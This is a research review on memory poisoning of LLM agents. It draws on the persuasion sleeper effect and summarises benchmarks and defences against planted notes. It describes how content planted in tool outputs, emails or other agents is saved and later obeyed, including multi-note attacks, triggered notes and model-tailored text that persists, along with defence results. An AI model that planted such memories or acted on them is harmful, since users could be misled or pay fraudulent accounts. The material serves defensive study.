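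Hovland's first explanation was that people forget the bad source and remember the message. He and Walter Weiss tested this in experiments, published in 1951, in which people read messages attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that messages from trusted sources lost influence over time, while those from distrusted sources kept theirs or gained slightly. But people could still name the distrusted sources at the follow-up. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people still remembered the source but no longer thought of it together with the message.

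Later researchers doubted the effect was real. A 1973 review called it so unreliable that psychologists would do better to assume it didn't exist. Researchers disagreed partly about what counts as a sleeper effect. In the stronger version, the discredited message gains influence. In the weaker version, it only loses less influence than the trusted message, which can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded.

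In seventeen experiments published in 1988, persuasion grew over time mostly when the warning about an unreliable source came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available studies and found a similar pattern. Persuasion grew over time when the message and the warning had both made a strong first impression. It grew more when the warning came last and people were able or motivated to think about the message.

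An agent can't gradually forget a warning as a person might, but a memory store can fail in both of the ways Hovland proposed. Consolidation can drop the warning, or save it in a separate note that a later search doesn't return. The second failure seems more likely when the warning comes late. Suppose an agent saves a travel tip from a website in the morning and learns that afternoon that the site invents its reviews. A later search for hotels may return the tip without the note about the site. Mao and colleagues found something similar with doubtful claims from users, where a retraction in conversation hardly reduced later failures.

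### Ten models with planted notes

Each of the 1,227 cases in MemPoison has a harmless history, some planted content, and a later task with one right answer and one planted answer. The planted content concerns a fact, a preference, an instruction or the state of a task, and it arrives in the user's messages, in a tool's output or from another agent. Gao and colleagues ran each case with and without the planted content, tried three kinds of memory store, and repeated everything five times.

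The ten models gave the right answer in 91–97% of cases without planted content, but gave the planted answer in 55–67% of cases with it. GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy without planted content and the highest rate of planted answers. This may be because models that are good at using their notes also make good use of planted ones.

The cases have three levels of difficulty for a defender. In the first, a single note is plainly harmful, and the models gave the planted answer 45% of the time. In the second, the harm is spread over several notes that each look harmless, and the rate was 52%. In the third, a note has no effect until a certain kind of task comes up, and the rate was 77%.

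To check that the notes caused these answers, the researchers removed them and ran the same tasks again. Between 89% and 96% of the planted answers changed to the right one. For pairs of notes, they also measured how far the effect depends on the combination:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much the answer changes when note $i$ is removed, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much it changes when both $i$ and $j$ are removed. Suppose the planted answer needs two notes and disappears completely if either is missing. Each $\Delta$ is then 1, and $\Omega$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each note separately contributes half the change, $\Omega$ is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. In the second level, $\Omega$ averaged 0.18, so the notes worked partly in combination. An agent could correctly name the source of every note and still draw the conclusion the attacker wanted.

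Agents gave the planted answer more often when the content came from a tool or another agent than when it came from the user. An agent that weighed its sources sensibly would do the opposite. This comparison isn't enough to establish the cause, though, because a memory store may also save tool output more readily or more completely than chat.

The type of store also mattered. Planted content was most effective in a store that keeps passages intact and least effective in one that splits them into separate facts, which tends to dilute it. Preserving sources therefore involves a tradeoff, because an intact passage is easier to trace but also retains the planted text.

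### How planted content spreads

*MemoryDojo* follows one piece of planted text through a long series of sessions. The text appears once, in a tool's output, and the agent then continues with ordinary office, travel, banking or Slack tasks. The benchmark has 155 such series and tests five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the main test, four of the systems stored some version of the text in at least 98% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. Retrieval varied more. A-MEM returned the text in 90% of later sessions, but Graphiti did so in only 33%. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only derived facts that left the text out.

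Retrieved text usually had no visible effect. With four of the memory systems, the agent followed the text's instructions in about a quarter of the sessions where the text was retrieved, and with Mem0 in about a seventh. Using another model to tailor the text to each memory system made it more effective. The table compares how often the agent complied in the session where it first read the text and in later tasks.

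| Memory system | Untailored, first session | Untailored, later tasks | Tailored, first session | Tailored, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25% | 21% | 19% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Letta | 24% | 15% | 26% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| Memora | 23% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

The untailored text had less influence later than at first, the reverse of a sleeper effect. The tailored text had more influence later with all five systems. The agent may have distrusted the text as tool output and trusted it as a memory, but these results don't establish that. The tailoring process selected texts for their effect on later sessions, so some of this difference was bound to appear, and the experiment had no condition in which the stored text kept a warning about its source.

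In series that mixed the four kinds of task, the influence of planted memories declined over successive sessions with four systems and stayed level with Letta, which always keeps a core memory in the agent's input. When the store already held about 50 harmless conversations, the agent complied with the planted memory in at most 5% of later tasks, but with Memora it still complied at least once in 45% of runs.

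*MemoryDojo* also distinguishes entries written in the first session from later entries with the same content. Later entries were present in 18–40% of the sessions where untailored text was retrieved, and in 37–63% of those where tailored text was retrieved. The harness excluded retrieved memories from the material used to write new notes, so the agent couldn't copy an old note directly into a new one. Some of the content may have spread when memory systems rewrote their existing entries. The rest must have passed through the agent's own messages and actions, or their results.

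A harness can mislead an agent even if it labels every memory's source correctly. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction and then saves a note about what it did. The harness correctly labels the note as the agent's own work, so in a later session the agent seems to have its own precedent for following the instruction. The note doesn't identify the outsider who planted the instruction unless the harness also recorded which memory prompted the action.

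People can be misled by their own answers in a similar way. Ayers and Reder describe an experiment in which people who gave a false detail on one test repeated it two days later about three-quarters of the time. They did so even when the first test allowed answers from the misleading text, so some of them presumably knew at the time where the detail came from.

### Nine weaknesses, few of them about sources

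*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) lists nine weaknesses that let outsiders plant memories. It groups them by whether they lie in the model, the prompt or the system around it. Some concern skills, procedures that an agent saves and reuses. The last column shows whether each weakness would remain if the agent knew the source of everything it read.

| Level | Weakness | If the agent knew every source |
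|---|---|---|
| Model | Doesn't reliably separate instructions from data | Could remain |
| Model | Can't reliably tell which source content came from | Would disappear |
| Prompt | Vague rules about what to save | Would remain |
| Prompt | Summaries that treat all sources alike | Would remain unless the rules used the source |
| System | No check before a note is saved | Would remain |
| System | All sources share one context | Less harmful |
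| System | Outsiders can influence when the agent summarises | Would remain |
| System | No check on new skills | Would remain |
| System | Repeated use reinforces a bad skill | Could remain |

Only one of the nine is itself a source error, although ignoring sources in a summary can easily lead to source loss. Dash and colleagues take that error from earlier research, and their benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can identify where information came from.

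The benchmark has 3,240 cases and tests two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On average across attack types, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. In a later session, the saved content influenced OpenClaw 17% of the time and Hermes 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

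The same model produced both results, so the gap comes from the harness. Hermes saves notes more freely and puts them into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search for them. Both rates might fall if the model judged sources better, but a developer could evidently reduce them a lot just by making the harness save and retrieve less.

### Which results involve a source error?

The benchmarks count planted answers and actions, so they don't measure how often the agent was wrong about a source, but some cases clearly involve such an error. *MemoryDojo* describes an email that misstates what the user wants, which the memory system then saves in a note as the user's preference. This is a role error made while writing the note, and it persists in every session that retrieves the note.

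Some planted memories can mislead an agent without a source error. In MemPoison, some of the planted content arrives in the user's own messages, so an agent that attributes it to the user is correct, even if the person typing meant to do harm. An agent may also remember correctly that a false price came from a certain website and believe the website. In Kwon's experiments, most models relied on a false note about Alice's clearance just as much when it named a user as the source, which suggests that planted notes would often work even if they kept their source labels.

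In their tests with email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the planted content with a label that marked it as external, and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. Agents apparently saved some of it anyway. But the published results don't separate these cases from the ones in which the agent fetched the content itself, so they don't show how much the label helped.

Testers could measure how much of a planted memory's effect depends on source errors by running each case twice, once with the notes as the store returns them and once with the true source restored. If the rate of planted answers fell from 60% to 45%, missing or wrong sources would account for 15 points. The other 45 would come from agents that trust the true source or don't use the source they are given.

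### Filtering by source or by content

Gao and colleagues tested one defence based on a memory's source and many based on its content. The source filter gives less weight at retrieval to memories from less reliable sources. The consistency check and the model judge examine each note before the harness saves it, and the novelty filter looks for unusual notes. The combined defence reweights memories as the source filter does, checks notes when the harness saves them, and filters for anomalies. The table gives averages across the models.

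| Defence | Right answers on clean tasks | Planted answers overall | One harmful note | Several innocent notes | Note with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Source filter | 94.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Novelty filter | 94.0% | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check | 93.7% | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model judge | 93.8% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
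| Combined | 93.8% | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Overall, the source filter prevented about one planted answer in six, while the consistency check and the model judge each prevented about two in three. The source filter was nearly useless against attacks that used a single note, but it did better than any other single defence against attacks spread over several notes. This is probably because a spread attack needs all its notes at once, so the filter only has to push one of them out of the results. To stop a single-note attack, the filter has to push out that particular note, and reweighting may leave it near the top when little else in the store is relevant.

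This comparison of source and content filters is uneven because the source filter only reweights notes at retrieval, whereas the strongest content checks can keep a note out of the store. A fairer comparison would let both kinds of filter block notes at the same point. The combined defence halved the rate of planted answers compared with the consistency check alone, so its other parts evidently help, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the source filter.

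Each of the five defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point, which is less than the typical variation the researchers report for a single model. Another defence, a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, lowered accuracy on clean tasks to 61%. With this filter, the models still gave the planted answer 59% of the time, compared with 63% without any defence.

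The source filter did little harm in testing, but that may not hold for every agent. A filter that distrusts tool output does little harm if the test tasks rarely need that output. For an agent that books travel, the most useful memories could include departure times from airline emails and prices from hotel websites, and its user would soon notice if the agent stopped recalling them.

Content filters can miss planted memories because a false fact can look exactly like a true one. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 68% of the planted content and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as commands to save something, but only 43% of those written as plain facts or records. Two of the other detectors flagged about half of the harmless content. Retraining or adapting the detectors improved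 them little overall and made the best one slightly worse.

When content looks ordinary, its source may be the only warning. Dash and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep untrusted text separate from the user's words and record where each memory came from. They didn't test either measure.

### When the trusted source was deceived

Suppose the user receives a convincing fake email about a new bank account for the conference in Lisbon. The user believes it and tells the agent, which saves "The user said on 3 March that the organisers' bank details have changed." The note accurately records what the user said and names the right source, but the agent still pays the wrong account when the invoice arrives.

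A source filter would pass this note, as it should pass nearly everything the user says. It would make the same mistake with a colleague, an official directory or another agent that had accepted a false claim. A source's good record is also less reassuring when someone is trying to deceive the agent, because an attacker has more reason to deceive a source the agent trusts.

Recording the whole chain of sources would partly help. A note that the user learned of the change from an email would give the agent a reason to check that email, and the harness could treat the claim as no more reliable than the least reliable source in the chain. But the chain often extends outside the system. If the user heard about the new account on the phone, the agent's records only go back to the user's message.

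A consistency check might catch the problem, since the new details conflict with the ones on last year's invoice, but it would also stop a genuine change of bank. The agent could ask the user to confirm, but the user has already been deceived and would probably say yes. It would do better to have the user call the organisers at the number on last year's invoice rather than one in the email.
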